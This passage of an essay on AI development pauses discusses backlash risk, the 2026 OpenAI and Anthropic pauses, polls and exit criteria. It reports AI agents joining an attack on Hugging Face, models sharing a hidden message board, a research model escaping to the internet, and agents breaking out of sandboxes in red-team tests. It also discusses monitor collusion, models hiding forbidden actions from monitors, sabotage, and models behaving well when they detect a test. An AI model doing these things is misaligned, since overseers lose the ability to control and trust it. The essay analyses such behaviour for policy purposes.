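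Bounded failures could still be very dangerous. The essay's argument for relying on AI systems to monitor one another assumes that they will not collude. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but this doesn't refute the assumption, because those agents were all taking the same kind of test, while a monitor would have a different task from the system it watched. A monitor that covered up for another system, or a model that kept pursuing the same hidden goal through unrelated tasks, would be stronger evidence of the worst danger. Researchers could look for both during a training pause, because the models they needed would already exist.

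## Would an uneventful AI pause discredit its advocates and weaken support for it?

An uneventful pause would be weak evidence against the warnings that led to it, but people might treat it as strong evidence. The people who called for the pause might then lose credibility, or the public and governments might stop wanting the pause to continue. Either can happen without the other.

Suppose a senator votes for a two-year limit on training new models, and a year later Chinese developers have caught up with American ones. She may believe in the danger as firmly as before but vote to lift the limit because it no longer stops anybody from building dangerous systems. She would then have stopped supporting the pause without losing respect for its advocates. Support for the more burdensome COVID-19 rules in the Netherlands may have fallen in a similar way.

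An AI pause might last for years even if the public decided that the people who predicted human extinction were cranks. Unions might still support it because it protects jobs, a company that had fallen behind because it gives it time to catch up, and the officials who enforce it because their careers could depend on it. Similarly, the US Senate voted to extend the ozone treaty two months after Matt Walsh's widely shared posts about the ozone scare.

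Advocates would also risk their credibility if nobody paused and no catastrophe came. What a pause adds is blame for its costs.

### The case for a backlash

Some of those costs would be easy to see, while people saved from a catastrophe would not know they had been saved. Investors would lose money, customers would wait longer for better products, and if a recession began during the pause, opponents would blame the pause for it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of the costs of even a brief and partial halt. The company wrote that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring required extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing being monitored.

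Competition would add to the visible drawbacks of a pause. A 2026 report, as summarised by Fudan University, argued that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. If rivals carried on and built more capable systems and nothing terrible followed, advocates could not credit the pause with preventing a disaster.

Some people who expect to need a pause one day therefore want to save it for later. They assume that willingness to pause, sometimes called "pausing credit", can run out. If governments will tolerate only six months of pausing in total, and advocates use them on models that turn out to be harmless, none will be left when the danger is close. A later pause should also achieve more, because researchers could study more advanced models during it.

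A 2023 online debate about pausing AI included a version of this plan called a "surgical pause". The leading developers would carry on until just before AI became dangerous, then stop for as long as their lead allowed. If Western companies were two years ahead of China, they could stop for just under two years. Supporters admitted that the plan's main weakness is that nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous or how long the lead is.

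A company that pauses alone uses up some of its lead over competitors. If it is six months ahead and stops for four months, its lead shrinks to two months. Public patience may not be used up in the same way. People who have accepted one pause might accept the next more or less readily, depending on how they think the first one went.

COVID-19 is the usual example of people losing patience with restrictions. An emergency can evidently leave a country less willing to act in the next one, even if it is better equipped. In an online discussion in 2026, one commenter doubted that countries were as well prepared for a pandemic as they had been in 2020, because of the political quarrels the restrictions left behind. The commenter thought opponents had been unorganised at first but had since had years to coordinate. Another replied that lockdowns disrupted everybody's life, while a halt to AI research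 would hardly affect most people. A third pointed out that the pandemic had also taught governments how to develop and produce vaccines very quickly.

The reply about lockdowns is fairly persuasive for a training pause, since people could keep using the models they already had. A long pause might harm the public far more, for example if better AI would have found new medicines. But patients would not know which medicines they had missed, just as they would not know which catastrophe they had escaped. Resentment would probably come first from companies, their investors and employees, who could see what they were losing and could afford to lobby.

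### The case for pausing early

In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026) credits Katja Grace with a concise case for pausing as soon as possible. Supporters of that view reject the idea of "pausing credit" and argue that one pause would make the next easier, because officials would know how to do it and the public would have seen that it was possible. At present, many people don't bother to support a pause because they think nobody could make it happen.

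This argument is stronger for some kinds of pause than for others. A government that enforces a pause needs inspectors, legal powers and a way to keep track of computer chips, and it could use all of them again. A company that only postpones a training run creates little that anybody else can use. A pause could also show people that pausing doesn't work, if some developers cheated and others found loopholes.

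The supporters also think a backlash is unlikely because much of the public already dislikes AI but feels powerless to stop it. If people saw their institutions change the course of a technology, they might demand more. A commenter objected that people have mixed feelings, since AI apps have topped the download charts for years. People who distrust AI may also distrust those who warn about it. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, argues that few people trust either the industry or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it.

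Their last argument is that waiting for certainty would mean waiting too long. Nobody knows exactly how dangerous the newest models are, the models are improving fast, and a pause can't begin as soon as somebody decides it is needed. Advocates must first win over politicians and the public, write workable rules, and then negotiate with other countries, which may agree only to a pause that starts two years later. A commenter replied that if the US government became alarmed, it could order the few large American developers to stop almost at once and work out the details later. That seems right, so the argument for starting early is much stronger for an international pause than for an American one.

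One commenter was about 50-50 on whether an early pause would make a later one more or less likely. The commenter worried about a "bad" pause, one that began while the immediate risk was low. China might catch up, or powerful interests might argue, perhaps correctly, that the pause had done little to reduce the risk.

If a backlash is as likely as a success, the case for waiting depends on how much each would change the chance of a later pause. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a pause in 2029 if nobody pauses now. If an early pause is equally likely to raise that chance to 60% or lower it to 20%, the average stays at 40%, and the decision should depend on what the early pause would achieve by itself. But if a success would raise the chance only to 50% and a backlash would cut it to 10%, the average falls to 30%, which is a good reason to wait. The commenter didn't estimate the size of either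 effect.

The public may also become more patient with a pause as evidence of the danger grows. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people who are sceptical about an international agreement today assume the dangers will stay abstract and controversial. If progress is gradual, he expects increasingly capable systems to make the threat visible. Zvi Mowshowitz describes something similar in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. In 2026, many people became far more alarmed when they learned that OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board for months, and that the company noticed only after the attack on Hugging Face. Another reader similarly argued that a pause in 2023 might well have looked pointless in hindsight, but that one in 2026 probably would not.

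However, growing alarm supports both sides of the argument. It makes a pause now less likely to look foolish, but it also suggests that a pause will be easier to win later, if the visible dangers come before the fatal ones.

### Pauses that outlived their purpose

Nobody in the 2023 debate was willing to defend the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for that spring, although several participants had signed its letter. Most thought developers would need more than six months to prepare their next large models anyway, so the pause would change nothing. When it ended, everyone would be in the same position as before, except that computers would have improved and rivals might have caught up. AI could then advance suddenly because developers would have faster computers to use. People could therefore most reasonably call a pause pointless if it was short, had a fixed end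 and came with no plan for using the time.

In *We're not ready*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him, but that he was less sure whether a partial pause would be good.

Another participant worried that restrictions would persist rather than provoke a backlash. He put the chance of open-ended restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years at between 10% and 50%. Some of his examples were moratoria that became bans, such as those on human cloning. Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident was supposed to last three months, but the country went on to close all its reactors, even though none had melted down in the meantime.

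Bans on cloning and Germany's turn away from nuclear power after Fukushima suggest that an uneventful pause doesn't always discredit its advocates. Sometimes the pause becomes normal, and people who want to end it have to argue that ending it is safe. But a cloning ban costs hardly anyone any money, while an AI pause would hold up one of the most valuable industries in the world. Many Germans had also opposed nuclear power for decades before Fukushima.

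The same participant also listed the moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1958 and led to the 1963 treaty banning tests above ground. The moratorium failed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks. It failed because a rival left it, which did not require the public to conclude that fallout was harmless. The failure did not prevent the stronger agreement of 1963. That is some evidence against a fixed stock of credit, although the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments in the meantime.

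Whether AI development resumes by default could matter as much as public opinion. Ord prefers the word "moratorium" to "pause" because a pause implies that development resumes automatically, while under a moratorium society has to decide to resume. A moratorium would therefore continue even if people lost interest after a quiet year.

### The developers' pauses of 2026

Two AI companies briefly stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI did so first, after its agents attacked Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services that the company did not name. It suspended reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI paused again in September, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company on how it used the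 time. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

| Pause | What stopped | Reason the company gave | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 (two weeks) | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its coming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | OpenAI strengthened its security and monitoring; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
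| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet | OpenAI tested its defences and fixed the flaws it found |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Pretraining of its next frontier model | No incident; more time for security and alignment | Still under way in early December |

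In late September OpenAI also halted the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

When OpenAI's September pause ended, the company could point to security flaws it had found, as well as a lack of disasters. It had set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they found unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites depend on, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These findings would make it hard to call the pause needless, though a critic could still ask whether OpenAI had to stop training to look for the flaws. Outsiders also had not confirmed that all the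 repairs worked. METR and Redwood Research said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for other weaknesses they had found in an earlier review.

Anthropic's delay is a purer precaution, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said when he announced it on 30 November that no incident had prompted it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. He does not call it a pause in AI development. In the essay announcing the delay, he wrote that stopping or pausing development was "both infeasible and undesirable", and that he wanted companies to slow down enough to proceed safely.

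Critics of these pauses, and of the calls for a wider slowdown, have mostly attacked the companies' motives. After AI company employees published an open letter on pacing in July, critics accused them of wanting rules that would protect their employers, of showing off their virtue and of being naive about China. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) says these complaints have merit and adds that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. In September, an article republished by EconoTimes, *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), asked whether the proposed slowdown was a safety pause or a "strategic retreat".

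The press treated Anthropic's delay more kindly. Reports such as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) repeated Amodei's explanation, but UA.News noted that Anthropic had sold shares to the public 11 days earlier and asked who would gain from the regulation he wanted. Rivals were divided about slowing down in general. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a slowdown, while some other technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Within hours of Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

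None of these critics argued that a pause had been needless because nothing went wrong during it. But they had little opportunity to, because the pauses were short and there was so much bad news in the months around them. KTVU lists break-ins by AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that came to light between July and September. The preparedness paradox depends on people forgetting why they were worried, and 2026 was too eventful for that.

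The sequence offers some support for the idea that one pause leads to another. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace" until the industry had shared safety standards (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). OpenAI paused again within weeks, and Anthropic followed in November. But OpenAI's second pause followed a new incident, which would explain it as well as habit would. Anthropic's delay is better evidence because no incident forced it, though Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September and had reason to act on his own advice.

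Anthropic may also become the first test of how people judge a precaution when nothing goes wrong afterward. If its next model turns out well, shareholders who bought in November could ask what the delay was for, and competitors will have gained at least six weeks. The company could point to its list of repaired vulnerabilities, but most shareholders won't be able to judge how much the repairs mattered.

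### Polls on slowing AI

Americans favoured a slower pace even before these incidents. In a spring 2025 Gallup poll of more than 3,000 adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities then developed more slowly. Another 9% chose developing those capabilities as quickly as possible instead, even if that meant fewer such rules. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults that autumn, 64% said that "superhuman" AI should not be developed until there is proof that it is safe and controllable, or should never be developed. About 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

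The wording helped produce these large majorities. Gallup asked about safety rules that might slow development, and people can want such rules without wanting development to stop. The institute's figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe with people who would never accept it, and the two groups would disagree about when to end a pause. The institute campaigns for a pause, which is a reason to read its questions closely, though Gallup's result points the same way.

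Neither poll can predict opinion after an uneventful pause. The respondents had not yet lived through a quiet year or felt any harm from a delay, and the questions did not mention a Chinese lead or a fall in their pension funds. Opinion can change quickly when circumstances do, as American expectations of Y2K did during 1999. The polls also don't show how much people care. As with disaster preparedness, people may approve of a pause in a survey and still not reward it at elections. Even a large majority might do little to defend a pause against strong industry opposition if most of them don't care much about it.

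A survey that asked the same people the same questions before, during and after a pause would be a better guide. It would need separate questions about how dangerous they thought AI would have been without the pause, whether they trusted the people who had warned them, and whether they wanted the pause to continue.

### Short and long pauses, with and without an incident

The risk of a backlash depends on how long a pause lasts and why it began. The table gives rough judgements for four cases in which no catastrophe occurs.

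| Kind of pause | Closest precedents | Advocates' credibility | Support for continuing | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, after an incident | OpenAI in 2026; the Gulf of Mexico drilling halt of 2010 | Probably safe | Holds, except among those who pay | Moderate |
| Short, as a precaution | Genetic engineering in 1974; GPT-2 in 2019; Anthropic in 2026 | Some mockery likely | Hardly tested before the pause ends | Low to moderate |
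| Long, after an incident | German nuclear power from 2011; COVID-19 restrictions | Safe at first, then fading | Depends on who bears the burden | Low |
| Long, as a precaution | The American ban on CFC sprays; bans on human cloning | Most exposed | Likely to fall unless the pause is cheap | Low |

A short pause after an incident is the easiest kind to defend, because its advocates can point to something that happened. But people who lose money from the pause still object. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US government halted deep-water drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for several months. Drilling companies and Louisiana politicians objected to the lost jobs almost at once. Oil was still leaking, so a quiet outcome could hardly have misled them. A court blocked the first version of the order. The OpenAI pauses met no such resistance, perhaps because the company imposed them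 on itself and they lasted only days or weeks.

A short precaution that proves uneventful mainly threatens its advocates' reputations. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain genetic engineering experiments until the risks were better understood. The halt ended the next year, when scientists agreed on safety rules, and no disaster followed. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had signed the request but soon came to think the fears were groundless. Others still cite the episode as a model of responsible science. Seven years after OpenAI held back GPT-2, people were still ridiculing its caution, but that did not stop developers from holding back models again in 2026. This evidence suggests that advocates can survive some embarrassment, but it comes from cases where few people outside a laboratory gave anything up.

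The precedents for long pauses after an incident conflict. German nuclear power never recovered from a three-month moratorium, but Dutch support for limits on visitors dropped during the first spring of the pandemic. The Dutch limits burdened nearly everyone every day, while Germans could get their electricity from other sources. An AI pause would resemble the German case for most of the public and the Dutch case for the industry. Which case policy would follow depends on how much influence the industry has, and we can't learn much about that from either precedent.

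Long precautions are the most vulnerable to the preparedness paradox, because people have no incident to remember and can cite the long quiet as evidence that the precaution was unnecessary. Such a measure can survive, as the American ban on most CFC sprays did. It took effect in the late 1970s, before anybody had observed the ozone hole, and stayed in force when scientists lowered their estimates of the damage. Manufacturers had cheap alternatives, so hardly anyone needed the ban lifted. Plans for wider American limits on CFCs, which would have cost more, stalled in the same years and revived only after scientists had found the hole. A long precautionary AI pause would be far more expensive than changing spray cans, and developers have no substitute to sell in place of more capable models. The pause would probably lose support before the danger was settled either way, and rivals and costs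 would contribute at least as much to that loss as the lack of a catastrophe.

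## How could a pause be set up so that its results can be judged fairly?

If a pause ends without a catastrophe, its supporters and opponents may both say that the outcome proved them right. This would be harder if they had agreed beforehand what to measure, who would judge the results, and which results would count against each side. Some possible results must count against the pause, because nobody can learn from the results if supporters would treat all of them as reasons to continue.

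### Predictions written down in advance

A useful prediction specifies a date, a probability, a measurement and the result that would count against the person making it. The open letter of 2023 gave no date or probability, which is why little that has happened since confirms or refutes it.

There is some evidence from medicine that advance commitments matter. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American trials of treatments to prevent or treat heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a benefit. Researchers then had to start registering in advance which outcome they would judge a treatment by, and only two of the 25 later trials reported a benefit. The later treatments may have been less promising, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But researchers who can choose the outcome afterwards can pick one that makes the treatment look effective.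 People judging a pause could likewise pick the evidence that suits them, since two years of AI news will contain something to support almost any view.

Supporters and opponents of a pause could each put a probability on every proposed prediction, then keep the predictions on which they disagree most. A prediction doesn't help if everyone expects it to come true. For example, supporters could safely predict that researchers will find security flaws in AI systems, and opponents could safely predict that some investors will lose money. Predicting that no catastrophe will happen during the pause is nearly as useless, because both sides expect that too.

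Opponents of a pause should make predictions as well. In an online discussion in 2026, one opponent treated that summer's delays to new models as a pause that had already begun. He or she predicted that nothing of value for AI safety would come of it, and that its supporters would next demand a halt to development and eventually a permanent one. Anyone can check the prediction about demands, but to check the one about safety, both sides would have to agree on what counts as "value" before the work began.

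### Conditions for ending a pause

Exit criteria are conditions stated in advance for ending or extending a measure. They make it harder for supporters to keep asking for more, and for opponents to declare the danger over after a quiet year. But they have little precedent. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mainly cover how a country may leave early.

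Proposals for an AI pause name some conditions for ending it. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

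*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In the conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions but do not settle the details.

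| Condition | Who suggests it | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad scientific consensus on safety | The 2025 Statement; MIRI's team has a similar condition | Partly, by surveying researchers, once somebody decides whom to ask and what share is enough |
| Strong public buy-in | The 2025 Statement | Yes, with polls, once somebody fixes the question and the percentage |
| A record, over years, of solving problems in AI alignment | MIRI's team | Only by relying on expert judgement |
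| Strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous AI | MIRI's team | Partly, by trying to break them |
| A globally monitored AI project that proceeds cautiously | MIRI's team | Its existence, yes; its caution, only with inside access |
| Five years have passed | Finke | Yes |

The preparedness paradox could help satisfy the public buy-in condition even if the danger had not changed. If a quiet pause persuades people that superintelligence was never dangerous, they may become more willing to let companies build it. The Statement guards against this by also requiring scientific consensus, but a quiet year may also influence scientists.

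Dates are easier to check, but reaching one doesn't show that AI is safe. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the timetable, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, which could show whether each country was obeying the pause. Finding out whether it was safe to restart would require testing the AI systems.

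Finke grades seven kinds of condition and finds the same trade-off. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but a poor guide to risk, while progress in safety research is a good guide but harder to verify. Finke rates the absence of AI incidents as a medium guide to risk, which seems too high because the most dangerous systems may not exist during a pause. People could also cause incidents on purpose to prolong the pause. Companies that wanted it to end would have an equally strong reason to meet whatever condition governments chose, whether or not their systems had become safer.

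Some companies have written their own conditions. Meta has promised to stop developing a model that reaches its "critical" risk threshold if it can't reduce the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Meta 50% for this part of its policy and asks for more detail on how development would stop. Outsiders can grade a published promise, but they have to take Meta's word that a model is below the threshold unless they can test it themselves.

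### Measuring the danger while the pause runs

The danger can grow during a pause even if everybody obeys the rules. Gan models an agreement between a leading country and one six months behind it. Both stop training better models but keep adding computing power, so the later the follower cheats, the faster it can match the leader's best model. It would need 12 months if it cheated at the start but only 5.7 months if it cheated two years later, which would leave the leader much less time to notice and respond.

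Both countries then need more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them after 18.9 months. Safety research that each side can verify delays that point to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring delays it to 31.8. These figures depend on assumed national payoffs and on the AI Futures Project's guesses about the pace of AI, so the exact months are unreliable. But they suggest that a first review after two years could come too late.

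A pause can also be too short. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a pause has to begin before the risk passes an agreed ceiling, last long enough for safety research to protect later models, and end before the developer's lead runs out. In the paper's example, a year of research with the usual spending on safety is not enough. Reviewers could therefore regularly compare how much time the research still needs with how much the lead still allows.

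They would also have to track how efficiently developers can train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a developer within a fixed computing limit could train a model that would have needed nine times as much computing at the start. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training, and Article XIII lets the treaty's technical body test permitted models to see whether the limits need to change.

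Outsiders might not learn the results. Under Article XIII, the technical body may give member governments a summary, but it may publish details only if its director-general thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Alarming results would meet that condition more easily than reassuring ones, so the public could get a biased picture even if the testers were honest. A fairer rule would be to publish every result on a fixed date, except details that would help someone build a dangerous system. The Planned Obsolescence post *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the much greater openness in Plan A, on the grounds that people could learn which research is dangerous and stop doing it.

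Good test results can also be falsely reassuring. Finke describes an experiment where paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. None of them succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If governments had treated the first result as meeting an exit criterion, they would have eased the limits on a system that outsiders could break in a week. Continued measurement works better when the testers change and the people being tested don't know the questions. The monitoring stations that detected illegal CFC-11 production had a similar advantage because they did not rely on the producers' reports.

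### Who should judge the results

The people who ordered a pause are badly placed to evaluate it. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a proposed international network of AI safety institutes that would oversee audits and could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes would know a great deal about the danger, but if they also wrote the final evaluation, they would be judging their own decision, as the US Senate committee did when it called Y2K a "crisis averted".

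After Y2K, Quiggin proposed properly evaluating preventive programmes afterwards and having "institutionally sanctioned skepticism" while a policy is under way. His model for this scepticism is the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, an official who collected evidence against making somebody a saint. Courts similarly provide a lawyer for a defendant whom everyone believes guilty. Such roles would protect people from the lopsided blame that Quiggin thinks discouraged scepticism about Y2K.

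He points out that Pope John Paul II abolished the office in 1983 and then created more saints than all his predecessors since the 16th century combined. This suggests that the office had been a real obstacle, though the pope had also relaxed other rules and plainly wanted more saints. It doesn't show that the earlier decisions were better, since an official who objects to everything will also block good candidates.

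In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, groups thought more originally when one member really disagreed than when someone had only been told to play devil's advocate. This suggests appointing a team of people who opposed the AI pause from the beginning, giving them the raw test results, and guaranteeing their right to publish. They should not have money at stake in the outcome, though this would rule out many of the best-informed opponents. A second team, made up of people who had supported the pause, could work from the same data.

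Quiggin himself doubts that such measures would have prevented the overspending on Y2K, but he thinks they might have reduced it and moved some of the money into general disaster preparation. For a pause, they might at most make it harder to continue an expensive policy out of habit, and they could not replace missing evidence.

### Telling people what a pause achieved

Even a sound evaluation may not change many minds. The closest experiments are about vaccines. In a 2015 study of about 300 Americans, Zachary Horne and his colleagues showed some participants photographs of children with measles, mumps and rubella, a mother's account of her son's measles, and a warning about the diseases. These participants' attitudes to vaccines improved more than those of participants who read that vaccines don't cause autism.

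But Brendan Nyhan and his colleagues had found in 2014, in a trial with 1,759 American parents, that photographs, a mother's story and facts about the diseases all failed to make parents more willing to vaccinate a future child. The photographs even increased belief in the false link between vaccines and autism.

One study measured attitudes and the other measured intentions, which may explain part of the difference. Both reminded people of a disease but did not tell them how many cases vaccination had prevented, so they are indirect evidence on averted harm. The studies also had real patients to show, whereas advocates of an AI pause would have no photographs of the catastrophe they believed they had prevented. They could show specific faults that researchers found during the pause, and the near-miss experiments suggest that visible damage persuades people better than a safe outcome does.

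People also have good reason to distrust an estimate of averted harm from those who called for the measure. In June 2020, a team at Imperial College London that included Neil Ferguson estimated that lockdowns and other controls had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries. Critics objected that the team's model attributed nearly all of the fall in transmission to government measures, including any fall that came from people being careful on their own. Ferguson had predicted the deaths and then helped estimate how many the controls had prevented, so the result was easy to dismiss, whatever its merits.

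A message is more convincing from somebody who gains nothing by it. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and her colleagues, a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power, but not when he argued for giving them less. If a pause turned up something important, a sceptic on the evaluation team should probably announce it. Supporters would also gain credibility by announcing the predictions they got wrong.

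### What happens if nobody decides

A pause can expire unless governments renew it, or it can last until they lift it. Toby Ord prefers a "moratorium", which is the second kind. The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear, because the pause then ends or continues by default.

Suppose that after five years the United States wants to resume development and China doesn't. Under Finke's recommendation, the agreement ends after five years unless the parties accept conditions for relaxing it or agree to a two-year extension, so the United States could end it by rejecting both options. The MIRI draft has no end date. It requires a review conference every three years, but changing the treaty takes a consensus of its executive council, whose first members are the United States and China. China could therefore keep the restrictions in place. The United States could withdraw with 12 months'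 notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

A pause that expires unless renewed forces its supporters to make their case again, which is useful if the danger was exaggerated. But developers who expect it to end can get ready to race, and everyone who wants to influence the decision knows when to lobby. If nothing goes wrong during the pause, supporters must also win the renewal vote when the danger seems most remote. A pause without an end date avoids these problems but could continue for years after the danger has passed, because nobody has to defend it.

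Past treaties don't show whether a pause should end or continue by default. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, initially ran for 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. The United States and Russia extended their New START agreement on nuclear arms once, and it has now expired. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but the United States left it in 2002. Whichever default governments choose, a fair test requires that the evaluation be due several months before they decide whether to continue the pause, so that they have to respond to it.

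### An illustration: a two-year pause

Suppose the United States and China ban large training runs for two years and restrict research into more efficient training, but let people keep using existing models. Before the pause, its supporters publish three predictions, and an institute that neither side controls keeps the test questions secret. The predictions and thresholds in this example are invented.

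| Prediction for month 24 | Measured indicator | If it comes true | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most capable existing model will hide a forbidden action from its monitors in at least 3% of tests | 1,000 tests by outside specialists | Supports the warning that developers can't yet trust such models | Counts against that warning, but less against warnings about future models |
| Training will become less than three times as efficient | Computing needed to match a fixed reference model | Supports the claim that the pause slowed AI progress | At about nine times, the old trend has continued and the research limits have not worked |
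| Monitors will catch at least 90% of planted sabotage, up from 60%, with no more false alarms | A blind test, with sabotage planted by a rival team | Supports easing the limits by one step | Below 70%, counts against the claim that a pause gives safety researchers useful time |

How much the first result should change anyone's mind depends on how likely each side thought it was. Suppose the prediction has an 80% chance of coming true if the supporters are right about the danger and a 30% chance if they are wrong. Someone who gave the supporters a 50% chance of being right should raise that to 73% if the prediction comes true and lower it to 22% if it fails. If the prediction failed because the model detected the test and behaved well in response, the result would be falsely reassuring, so the specialists would also have to look for signs of that.

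The third prediction is the easiest to explain away. If monitors still catch only 65% of the sabotage, supporters could say the problem is harder than they thought and researchers need more time. They should therefore agree beforehand that a result below 70% rules out extending the pause for that reason unless they have a new research plan. A result between 70% and 90% would leave the question open.

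The institute would publish interim results at months 6, 12 and 18, along with an estimate of how quickly a cheater could catch up. In Gan's example, cooperation would break down about five months before the pause ended, unless the two countries also carried out safety research that each could verify.

The hardest combination of results would be finding that a model often deceives its monitors and that monitoring has hardly improved. The danger would look more real than before, but the pause would have done little to reduce it. Governments might still extend the pause to keep more capable models from being built, but they could no longer justify it by promising that current research only needed more time.
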